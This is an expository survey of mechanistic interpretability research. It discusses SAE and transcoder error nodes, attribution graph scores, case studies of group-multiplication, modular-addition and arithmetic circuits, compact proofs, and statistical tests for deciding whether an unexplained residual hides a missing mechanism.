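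In the circuit diagram that Marks and colleagues published for this task, the error node at layer 17 strongly influences a layer 18 feature for plural subjects. The researchers suspected that the errors mattered because the model used them to compute this feature. They removed the errors again and reset the feature to its original value, but the reset had no effect, so the simple version of their hypothesis was wrong. However, restoring the 25 most important features at layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and restoring 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. When they also restored features at neighboring layers, up to layer 21, just a few features were enough to completely reverse the effect of removing the errors.

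So most of the damage reaches the output through a limited set of known features. The researchers suggest that the model may build these features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer can't detect the unfinished parts. They call this cross-layer superposition. The errors could also contain complete features that the SAEs never learned, or older, redundant versions of the known features.

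The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The restored features may already indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, in which case resetting them would supply the answer regardless of what went wrong earlier. Restoring later features could also repair the damage if the averaged errors had merely distorted the residual stream. The researchers say that a successful restoration is compatible with their hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

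Removing errors at four consecutive layers did the most damage at layers 14 to 17 and had little effect from layer 18 on. But once the researchers had restored the 25 features per layer, removing the errors at layers 19 to 23 as well sometimes improved the score. Replacing the errors with zero also worked better than replacing them with their averages. Both results would be surprising if each error node contained one more useful piece of the mechanism.

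### Attribution graphs match the model by construction

A newer method replaces the MLPs themselves with features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σⱼ W(j→l) a(j), with j running from 1 to l,

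where a(j) contains the feature activations at layer j and W(j→l) determines what they add at layer l. A feature that persists through many layers can then appear once in the circuit instead of once per layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced this method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and call the result the replacement model. In an 18-layer language model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original's top next-token prediction on about half of the test prompts, and the transcoder's errors changed the prediction on the rest.

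To analyze one prompt, they use a local replacement model. They first run the original model and save each MLP output y(l) at every token. They then add an error node, equal to y(l) − ŷ(l), to the transcoder's prediction:

ŷ(l) + [ y(l) − ŷ(l) ] = y(l).

The local replacement model also fixes the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, so it must reproduce the original output on that prompt exactly, however poor the transcoder is. Even if every feature were inactive, the error nodes would contain the complete MLP outputs and the match would still be exact, so an exact match on the original prompt is no evidence that the features explain anything.

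Once these quantities are fixed, each node has a linear effect on later ones. The attribution graph shows these effects from the input tokens, through features, to the logit of the predicted token. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show what an error affects but not where it came from.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of such a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define them from the shares of each node's input. If A(v,u) is the direct effect of node u on node v, the share of v's input that comes from u is

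Â(v,u) = |A(v,u)| / Σ |A(v,w)|, summing over all nodes w.

A path's weight is the product of the shares along it. The influence of one node on another is the total weight of all the paths between them. The matrix Â + Â² + Â³ + … contains these totals for every pair of nodes.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the final logit that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit.

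Consider an invented graph with one input token, features F1 and F2, and error nodes E1 and E2:

| Receiving node | Direct effects on it | Shares of its input |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Token +4 | Token 100% |
| F2 | F1 +3, E1 −1 | F1 75%, E1 25% |
| Final logit | F2 +6, F1 −2, E2 +2 | F2 60%, F1 20%, E2 20% |

The token influences the logit through F1 alone, with a weight of 0.20, and through F1 and F2, with a weight of 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The replacement score is therefore 0.65. The errors contribute the other 0.35, with 0.20 from E2 and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 from E1.

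For the completeness score, the logit has a weight of 1, F2 a weight of 0.60 and F1 a weight of 0.65. Their shares of input from sources other than errors are 0.80, 0.75 and 1. (The token and the error nodes have no inputs, so the calculation leaves them out.) The score is

(1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 0.84.

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. In a chain of ten steps where each node gets 5% of its input from an error, the completeness score is 0.95, but the replacement score is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. A completeness score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that features account for 95% of the computation from the input to the answer.

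Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores over the same 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they choose the active features:

| How the transcoder chooses features | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
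| Thresholds estimated after training | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed total, divided freely between layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, about 38% of the influence on the answer came from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Those models have fewer layers than Qwen's 36, which gives errors fewer chances to accumulate, but the transcoders and prompts also differ.

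The scores don't simply follow reconstruction quality. The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence.

The replacement score measures how much activity passes through features, not how much of the final answer they explain, so extra paths can raise it without explaining anything more. Suppose the invented graph had two more features that depend only on the input token, one adding 4 to the final logit and the other subtracting 4. They cancel exactly, so the logit and the effects of the error nodes stay the same. But the score uses absolute values, so both features add to the total and the score rises from 0.65 to 0.81. Two canceling error nodes would lower the score in the same way.

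### Frozen attention leaves no error node

An attribution graph can also omit part of the mechanism without an error node to indicate the omission. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that the edge weights are exact only for the given attention patterns and normalization divisors. The graph omits how those were computed, so it shows what information an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

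The IOI circuit shows how serious this omission can be. The name mover heads copy "Mary" because earlier heads have detected that "John" occurs twice and steered attention away from it. If a researcher fixes the name movers' attention patterns, a graph can trace the answer from the token "Mary" to the final logit. But the detection and steering steps affect the answer mainly through those fixed patterns, so the graph omits most of the explanation for why the model chose "Mary". This can happen even if the transcoder reproduces every MLP perfectly and the replacement score is 1.

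Hanna and Ameisen studied a similar case in which Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the line is about to end make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it can copy information about the rhyme. The edge weights don't explain why the model attends there, so Hanna and Ameisen provided separate causal evidence for this step.

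Kamath and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. An attention head multiplies a query vector from the current token by a key vector from an earlier one. If each vector is a sum of features and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ,

where qᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the query and kⱼ is the contribution of feature j to the key, with the errors included as additional terms. In the couplet example, a large term could pair "near the end of a line" at the current token with "end of a line" at the earlier token.

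Errors now accumulate in the account of attention too. If features supply 90% of both the query and the key, and all the terms contribute evenly in the same direction, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score. Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because each attention weight depends on the scores for all the earlier tokens. The software that Draye and colleagues described in 2026 still kept attention fixed, and they listed attention attribution as an important next step.

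### What influence through an error node establishes

If a large share of influence passes through an error node, the chosen features miss something at that layer and token that affects later parts of the graph. This is a good reason to call the explanation incomplete at that point, but a weaker reason to say that the node contains a missing mechanism, since known features with slightly wrong strengths also leave an error.

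The influence may not even affect the choice between the answers. Hanna and Ameisen found a comparable case among ordinary features. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B, the largest model they analyzed this way, represents the word "accountant" in advance and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". The features for the planned word carried only a small share of the total influence on the article, and they think much of the rest came from features that support both "a" and "an". Yet setting the planned-word features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" when it was correct.

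An error node with 30% of the influence could support two candidate answers equally, while one with only 2% could determine which answer wins. Researchers can check this by tracing the difference between the answers' logits instead of a single logit, then changing the error node and measuring whether the difference moves as predicted. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found that the estimated importance of the residual stream's error nodes closely matched the effect of changing each node. This supports a causal claim about those nodes on that task, but the researchers still couldn't say what the errors contained.

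## Unexplained residuals that were followed up

In a few cases, researchers went back to an incomplete explanation and found what it had missed, although nobody has worked out what the error nodes in sparse feature circuits contain. The best-documented cases involve small networks that learn a single mathematical task, where a researcher can run the network on every possible input.

### Three explanations of one network

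One such task is to combine two permutations of five objects. A permutation is a rearrangement, and doing one after another always gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs, each with one right answer. The permutations and the rule for combining them form the group S₅. The network turns both permutations into numbers, adds them in a single hidden layer of neurons, and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

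Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this network with representation theory, which assigns each permutation g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. They proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the inputs a and b, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the logit

tr[ ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ],

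where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations, one made of single numbers and one of 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. This left about 15% of that variance unexplained, along with 12% of the variance in the activations of most neurons. They could remove either residual without harming performance, and keeping only the explained part of the logits cut the loss by 70%. They suggested that the 12% was a by-product of using ReLUs to multiply matrices.

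Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices, except those that are single numbers. They changed their minds because of a histogram of the values entering one neuron's ReLU. The values fell on a few separate levels, each corresponding to a coset, a block of related permutations. For example, S₅ divides into five blocks of 24 according to where each permutation moves object 1.

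Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 5, so object 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron's input from the first permutation depends only on j and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. Its input from the second depends only on k and has the opposite sign, so the two cancel when j = k. The neuron's firing therefore rules out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

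To check how common this was, Stander and colleagues divided the sum of each neuron's variances within cosets by its total variance. This ratio is 0 for a neuron that is constant on every coset. Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆ (the permutations of six objects), over 99% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority scored below 0.000001.

They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. This should lower the loss if a neuron tests whether two inputs cancel, because the neuron would respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own account equally well.

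Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Their account starts from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the 4 × 4 matrices, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair (b, b′) of these vectors, which makes 25 pairs. For inputs x and y, a pair adds this amount to the logit of candidate answer z:

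−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[ bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ ].

The vector a is the same for all 25 pairs. Adding up all the pairs gives a logit that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves every object in place exactly when z is the correct answer.

This account solved a puzzle from the first paper. Another representation of S₅ also uses 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn it much less often. Its smallest set of vectors has ten members instead of five, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

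The new formula may also explain some of the unexplained 15%. Under this formula, the logit is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), and the trace that Chughtai and colleagues measured is only one such sum. They would have counted the rest of the weighted sum as a residual, although the same neurons produce it. If this is right, the residual was part of the output of a mechanism they had misdescribed, and removing it did no harm because the trace alone favors the right answer.

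### Testing the explanations with proofs

Each new account fitted the evidence for the previous one, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The proof starts with an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the margin by which this network's logit for the right answer exceeds its highest logit for a wrong one, and an upper limit on how much smaller the real network's margin could be. If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right, so the input counts toward the guaranteed accuracy. If the limit is 6, the input doesn't count, although the real network may well be right, so a bad explanation can put the guaranteed accuracy far below the real accuracy but never above it.

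Trying every input also gives a perfect guarantee, but it requires no understanding, so a proof is evidence for an explanation only if it takes less work than that. The proof for the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Using the coset account, they could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for any of them. The coset account leaves some details open, and the researchers had to fill these with worst-case assumptions that may have been too harsh, so the result doesn't refute it. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but only about 0% for roughly as many.

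They then looked inside the networks with poor guarantees. In 45 of the 100 networks they found a definite departure from their account, where either the vector a varied between neurons or some of the pairs were missing. They suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in another way, but they claim to understand only about half of the networks. All 100 had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so no one could have used those properties to tell which networks worked differently.

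Causal experiments were also less decisive than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to a network to which the coset account can't apply, and the results still supported that account.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers found the missing structure in the group networks without tracing it from the residual, but in modular addition the residual itself follows a simple formula. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, where a total of 59 counts as 0, much as 13 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had previously found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, a method now called the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use the same circle differently.

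Those networks average the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3 and 12 and 4 both add up to 4 (modulo 12), and both midpoints lie on the line from the center through 2, so the direction of the midpoint determines the sum. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disk. It works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

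The two algorithms give these logits for the answer c, where w is the angle that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by measuring how the correct answer's logit varied with the difference a − b, which matters only in the pizza formula. Accuracy couldn't separate them because both kinds of network could solve the task. They took the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided the average by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit. They got 0.85 for a standard transformer and 0.17 for one whose attention they had fixed to treat both numbers alike.

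They next isolated single circles in the second network and compared its logits with both formulas. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance, and the pizza formula, which multiplies the clock formula by one extra factor, explained about 99%. As with Mercury's orbit, the residual was a sign that the account of the known part was wrong. The network doesn't run the clock algorithm and then correct its output, so a search for an additional component would have failed.

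Attention may also explain why the networks differ. The clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock.

A single circle also leaves some of the network's behavior unexplained, because the pizza algorithm fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 100% with six, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A researcher who had found only one circle would have missed other copies of a known mechanism.

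### Arithmetic as many small rules

Language models trained on general text do arithmetic less neatly. Earlier studies had located the attention heads and MLPs responsible but hadn't explained how the MLPs compute the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), using several models, mainly Llama3-8B, and prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.96, so by that measure almost nothing was missing. But the score did not show how the model calculates, because a few attention heads only copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model do the rest of the computation. They therefore examined individual neurons in these MLPs. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep the score high, or about 3,200 across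 16 layers.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The answer, 158, satisfies several rules at once, and the neurons for each rule raise its logit a little. No single neuron determines the answer. The researchers call this collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

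The researchers listed rule types by looking at activation patterns, and assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. This classified 91% of the neurons. The other 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, had no pattern they could identify.

A long enough list of rules will fit some neurons by accident, so the ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that matched the rule, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

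The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer heuristics to apply to prompts the model got wrong, but on average slightly more neurons had heuristics that applied to them. Together, though, the neurons supported the correct answer somewhat less on those prompts.

This case falls between a missing mechanism and structureless error. Short rules predict when most of the neurons act, so their combined effect can be described much more briefly than by listing activations. But the rules don't form one algorithm, and finding one of them explains only a small part of the answer. A researcher who expected the column-by-column addition taught in school could have searched the MLPs without finding it and dismissed the neurons' effect as noise.

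### Guaranteed accuracy and structureless error

The proofs for the group networks followed a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues described in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Their explanation is that the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

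A proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out by assuming that it does the greatest possible harm. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the worst values they could take. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, of which these are typical:

| What the proof does | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
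| Runs every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same, but takes more of the worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls as the proofs get shorter, although the networks are the same. Much of the drop in the guarantee comes from combining worst cases. Suppose one part of a network lowers the margin by 5 only when the last number is even, and another lowers it by 5 only when the last number is odd. The margin always falls by exactly 5, but a proof that considers each part separately has to allow for a fall of 10, which would require the last number to be both even and odd.

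Errors compound even faster when matrices are multiplied. In these networks, the attention scores depend mainly on a product of four matrices. One pattern dominates the product, with a strength of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next, so "attend to larger numbers" is almost a complete description. To save work, Gross and colleagues tried to approximate each of the four matrices by its own dominant pattern. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

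Suppose, for example, that each of four matrices makes vectors ten times longer in one direction and doesn't change their length in any other. An error keeps its original size if it avoids the stretched direction every time, but becomes 10,000 times as large if it lies along that direction every time. A proof with no information about the error's direction has to allow for the larger value. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the error stays small, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work.

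These leftovers are structureless in the sense that nobody has found a short reason why they stay small. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no such reason that a person could understand. They didn't prove this, and some of their own results are a reason not to assume it yet. The guarantee rose from 34.9% to 70.2% when they used the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with one of their inputs, so that part of the loss did have a short explanation.

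They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they think, because they don't understand how the network copies numbers so compactly. So this residual may well contain an undiscovered mechanism, even though another residual in the same network may be structureless.

A guarantee can be low even when the unexplained parts barely affect the answers. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of word order on attention to zero, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to account for the worst that this effect could do, while an ablation measures what it does on the inputs tested. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation. That seems right for high guarantees, but a guarantee may be low only because nobody has found a good proof.

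### How often a residual hides a mechanism

Follow-up work found a different organized algorithm for group multiplication and for modular addition, and a collection of small rules for arithmetic. For the largest-of-four task, it found errors with no known summary. These cases are well known because the researchers found something worth reporting, so we can't use them to estimate how often a residual comes from a missing mechanism.

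Some of the studies include a fairer sample because the researchers trained many networks from random starting points and counted the ones they couldn't explain. Wu and colleagues' account gave a strong guarantee for 45 of 100 networks. They could say how another 45 departed from the account, but that is less than knowing what those networks compute instead. The remaining ten or so had weaker guarantees, and they didn't identify why.

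Zhong and colleagues explained an even smaller share. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. They left the other networks for future work. Those networks also correctly answered every sum held back from training, so they must have learned some general method, and they probably contain mechanisms that nobody has described.

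These counts come from conditions that make a mechanism easier to find than it would be in an ordinary language model. The networks are tiny, and mathematicians had worked out the structure of the tasks long before. Stander and colleagues could compare every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅, but no such list exists for what a language model might compute. They also chose networks with perfect test accuracy, partly because such networks tend to have cleaner circuits. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

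Publication adds a further bias. A researcher who investigates a residual and finds nothing has little to publish, while a discovery such as copy suppression, which later explained some of the backup behavior in IOI, becomes a paper. Published null results are often checks within larger studies, such as the unsuccessful search for backup circuits in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* and the feature reset that failed to repair the damage from removing SAE errors in Gemma 2 2B.

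There is also a bias in the other direction, because a large model may contain organized mechanisms that current methods can't detect. A failed search would then look like evidence of noise. Even in the group networks, two teams believed they had a complete account before a third found structure that both had overlooked. To estimate how often residuals come from missing mechanisms, researchers would have to choose a set of residuals in advance, spend similar effort on each, and publish every outcome.

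## Tests that separate missing mechanism from noise

A faithfulness score of 87% doesn't show why the other 13% is missing. Seven tests can help separate a missing mechanism from noise, but each can give the wrong answer.

### Sampling error and the choice of ablation

In the least demanding test, the gap between circuit and model should be several standard errors from zero and stay about the same size under mean, resample and optimal ablation. A gap that disappears with more prompts, or changes sign when the replacement values change, is probably noise. Many researchers skip even the standard-error check. Méloux and colleagues note that circuit studies seldom report uncertainty estimates.

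Compensation can pass this test too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that language models compensate when experimenters zero their retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. They also compensate for quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.

A gap that passes the test may still not come from a missing mechanism, because 200 small unrelated effects would also pass. The different ablation methods may also share an error, because ablating most of a network puts the remaining parts into an unfamiliar state whatever replacement values are used.

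### What a correct circuit leaves over

To find out how large a gap a correct circuit can have, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr compiles such networks, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they replaced some activations with ones from other inputs. The output had to change as the known circuit predicted if the replaced activations were inside the circuit, and stay the same otherwise.

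They then mean-ablated everything outside the planted circuit in 16 of these networks. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%, with a median of about 90%, even though ablating any single outside component had changed at most 4% of the answers. On the two tasks with numerical answers, accuracy was 0% and 52.5%, partly because an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original to count. Widening that margin to 0.25 raised accuracy from 0% to 84% for the first network.

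These gaps may not come entirely from the ablation. Training penalized components outside the circuit one at a time, so several of them could have learned to contribute together. Gupta and colleagues changed the procedure for later networks to discourage backup behavior. The networks are also far simpler than a language model. Still, a score of 87% on its own is weak evidence that a circuit is incomplete.

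### Prediction on new prompts

If the gap has a systematic cause, a short rule should predict which prompts show it, even among prompts that weren't used to find the rule. To test this, a researcher can calculate the gap on each prompt, fit a rule to half of the prompts and measure its R² on the other half. An R² near zero on the second half favors noise, even if the rule fit the first half well. A regression on 100 prompts with 20 irrelevant properties will, by chance, explain about 20% of the variance in the data used to fit it.

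The rule has to be short, because a sufficiently flexible predictor could match every gap by imitating the whole network.

A rule that predicts the residual on held-out prompts may only have learned their template, since prompts from the same template are so similar. Holding out whole templates is safer. If hard prompts fail first under any kind of damage, a rule that identifies hard prompts will also predict the residual, even though the circuit lacks nothing specific to them. For SAE errors, predictability is even weaker evidence of a missing mechanism, because a dictionary that makes every feature slightly too weak leaves a perfectly predictable error.

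### Concentration in a few components

A researcher can return omitted components to the circuit and see how quickly the gap between the circuit and the full model closes. If four of 100 omitted heads close most of it, those four are good candidates for a missing mechanism. If each head closes about a hundredth of it, the gap is more likely to be a sum of many small effects.

Selecting the few heads with the largest estimated effects exaggerates how concentrated the residual is in a few heads. If 118 omitted heads had no effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02 logits, the five highest estimates would still add up to about 0.2 logits by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by ranking the heads on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another.

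When components interact, ablating them one at a time can hide how much of an effect is concentrated in a few of them. In a transformer analyzed in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), accuracy on a test task was 84.3%. Zeroing four attention heads one at a time lowered it by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, so single ablations would have missed almost half of their joint effect.

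A component with a large effect may be one the model needs for almost everything. When Gupta and colleagues resample-ablated only the first MLP in GPT-2 small, the answer changed on 99.9% of IOI prompts. That doesn't show that the MLP is part of a mechanism specific to IOI. Conversely, organized computation can be spread widely, like the arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in thousands of neurons.

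### Graded response to intervention

An experimenter can weaken a component in steps instead of removing it entirely. A residual that changes steadily with the strength of the intervention probably reflects a real connection inside the network. One that appears only at full ablation, or varies erratically between steps, may come from pushing the network into a state it does not normally reach.

Gong and colleagues scaled down the three name movers in IOI and measured the size of other heads' outputs relative to the intact model:

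| Share of the name movers' output removed | Known backup heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 1.006 |

The backups grew by almost the same amount at each step, so they respond to partial removal as well as complete removal. The random heads are an important comparison, because many small unrelated effects can also add up to a smooth curve. But these figures describe the backups as a group, so an individual backup could still switch on suddenly.

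A smooth curve can combine several causes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* divides compensation into reduced opposition from copy-suppression heads, the response of other heads and MLPs, and the final normalization. When ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, total compensation was 0.97 logits, and the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of that. The curve's slope also can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, since the dose law of Ahmad and colleagues allows both.

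This test can miss a real mechanism that switches on at a threshold. The choice of score can also create a false threshold. As *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out, accuracy can't fall below its floor and is coarse near its ceiling, so a steadily growing effect may seem to start late or stop early.

### Controls matched for damage

To show that a residual depends on a particular component, the researcher has to remove other components of similar overall importance as controls. A residual that appears only after the original removal favors a specific mechanism, while one that also appears after most of the controls is probably caused by general disruption. The known IOI backups passed such a test, with equally harmful ablations as the controls.

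The four heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also pass. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%, but it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.096, nearly as much as the 0.117 from zeroing the original four.

A random control matched only on the number of components can be badly misleading. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing six attention layers from a small Qwen model gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 625. Removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154, with a standard deviation of 81,609 over five trials. Some of the random sets included early layers that the whole model depends on, so the comparison provides little evidence about attention.

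Even careful controls can give different results. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares chosen sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model with random sets from the same layers, and with random sets that also match how much the heads attend to the image. One chosen set beat all 20 random sets matched on both properties, but not all 20 matched on layer alone.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of B random sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the p-value is

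p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

With 20 controls the p-value can't fall below 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004. A low p-value doesn't help if the experimenter intervened at the wrong place in the code and ablated a different quantity. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* lists this error as a hazard.

### More capacity for the explanation

A researcher can enlarge the explanation by adding heads to a circuit, adding features to a dictionary or allowing more features to be active at once, then measure how the residual changes. If a mechanism is missing, the residual should drop clearly once the explanation can include it, and further additions should help much less. Structureless error tends to shrink gradually instead.

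The residual can also shrink while the explanation gets worse. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. With four active features, the SAEs recovered all 22 and had a reconstruction error of 0.0106. With 13 active features, the error fell to 0.0003, but the SAEs recovered only 11% of the true features. Thirteen directions can reproduce a vector of eight numbers without matching what the network represents.

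Bal also found that a dictionary can contain a feature with the right direction that doesn't activate when it should. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features never activated when the true feature was present, compared with two of 22 in a well-trained one. Researchers should therefore check whether a dictionary needs more training before concluding that it is too small.

### Random networks as a baseline

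An SAE can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. Each SAE had 64 features per activation dimension, and 32 features in total could be active at once. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to try to identify the tokens that activated each feature.

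In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models on both this task and explained variance. The difference in description scores was larger for the smallest models than for the largest. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time scored near chance, so the test could detect features with no pattern.

Most features in the random copies responded to one or a few tokens, such as the word "tasks". In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve the sparse structure already present in text, or even add to it. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

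If a dictionary leaves 25% of the variance unexplained in both a trained network and a randomized copy of it, we can't attribute that 25% to something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using the same p-value formula with randomized networks as the controls. Randomizing only one block of the network gives a more demanding comparison, because a fully random network can't do the task and is easy to outperform.

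### Networks trained from other seeds

A residual that recurs in networks trained from different random starting weights is unlikely to be an accident of one network, especially if it depends on the prompts in the same way. A different pattern in each network favors noise. Researchers should compare effects rather than head labels, because head 9.6 in one network may correspond to a head with a different number in another.

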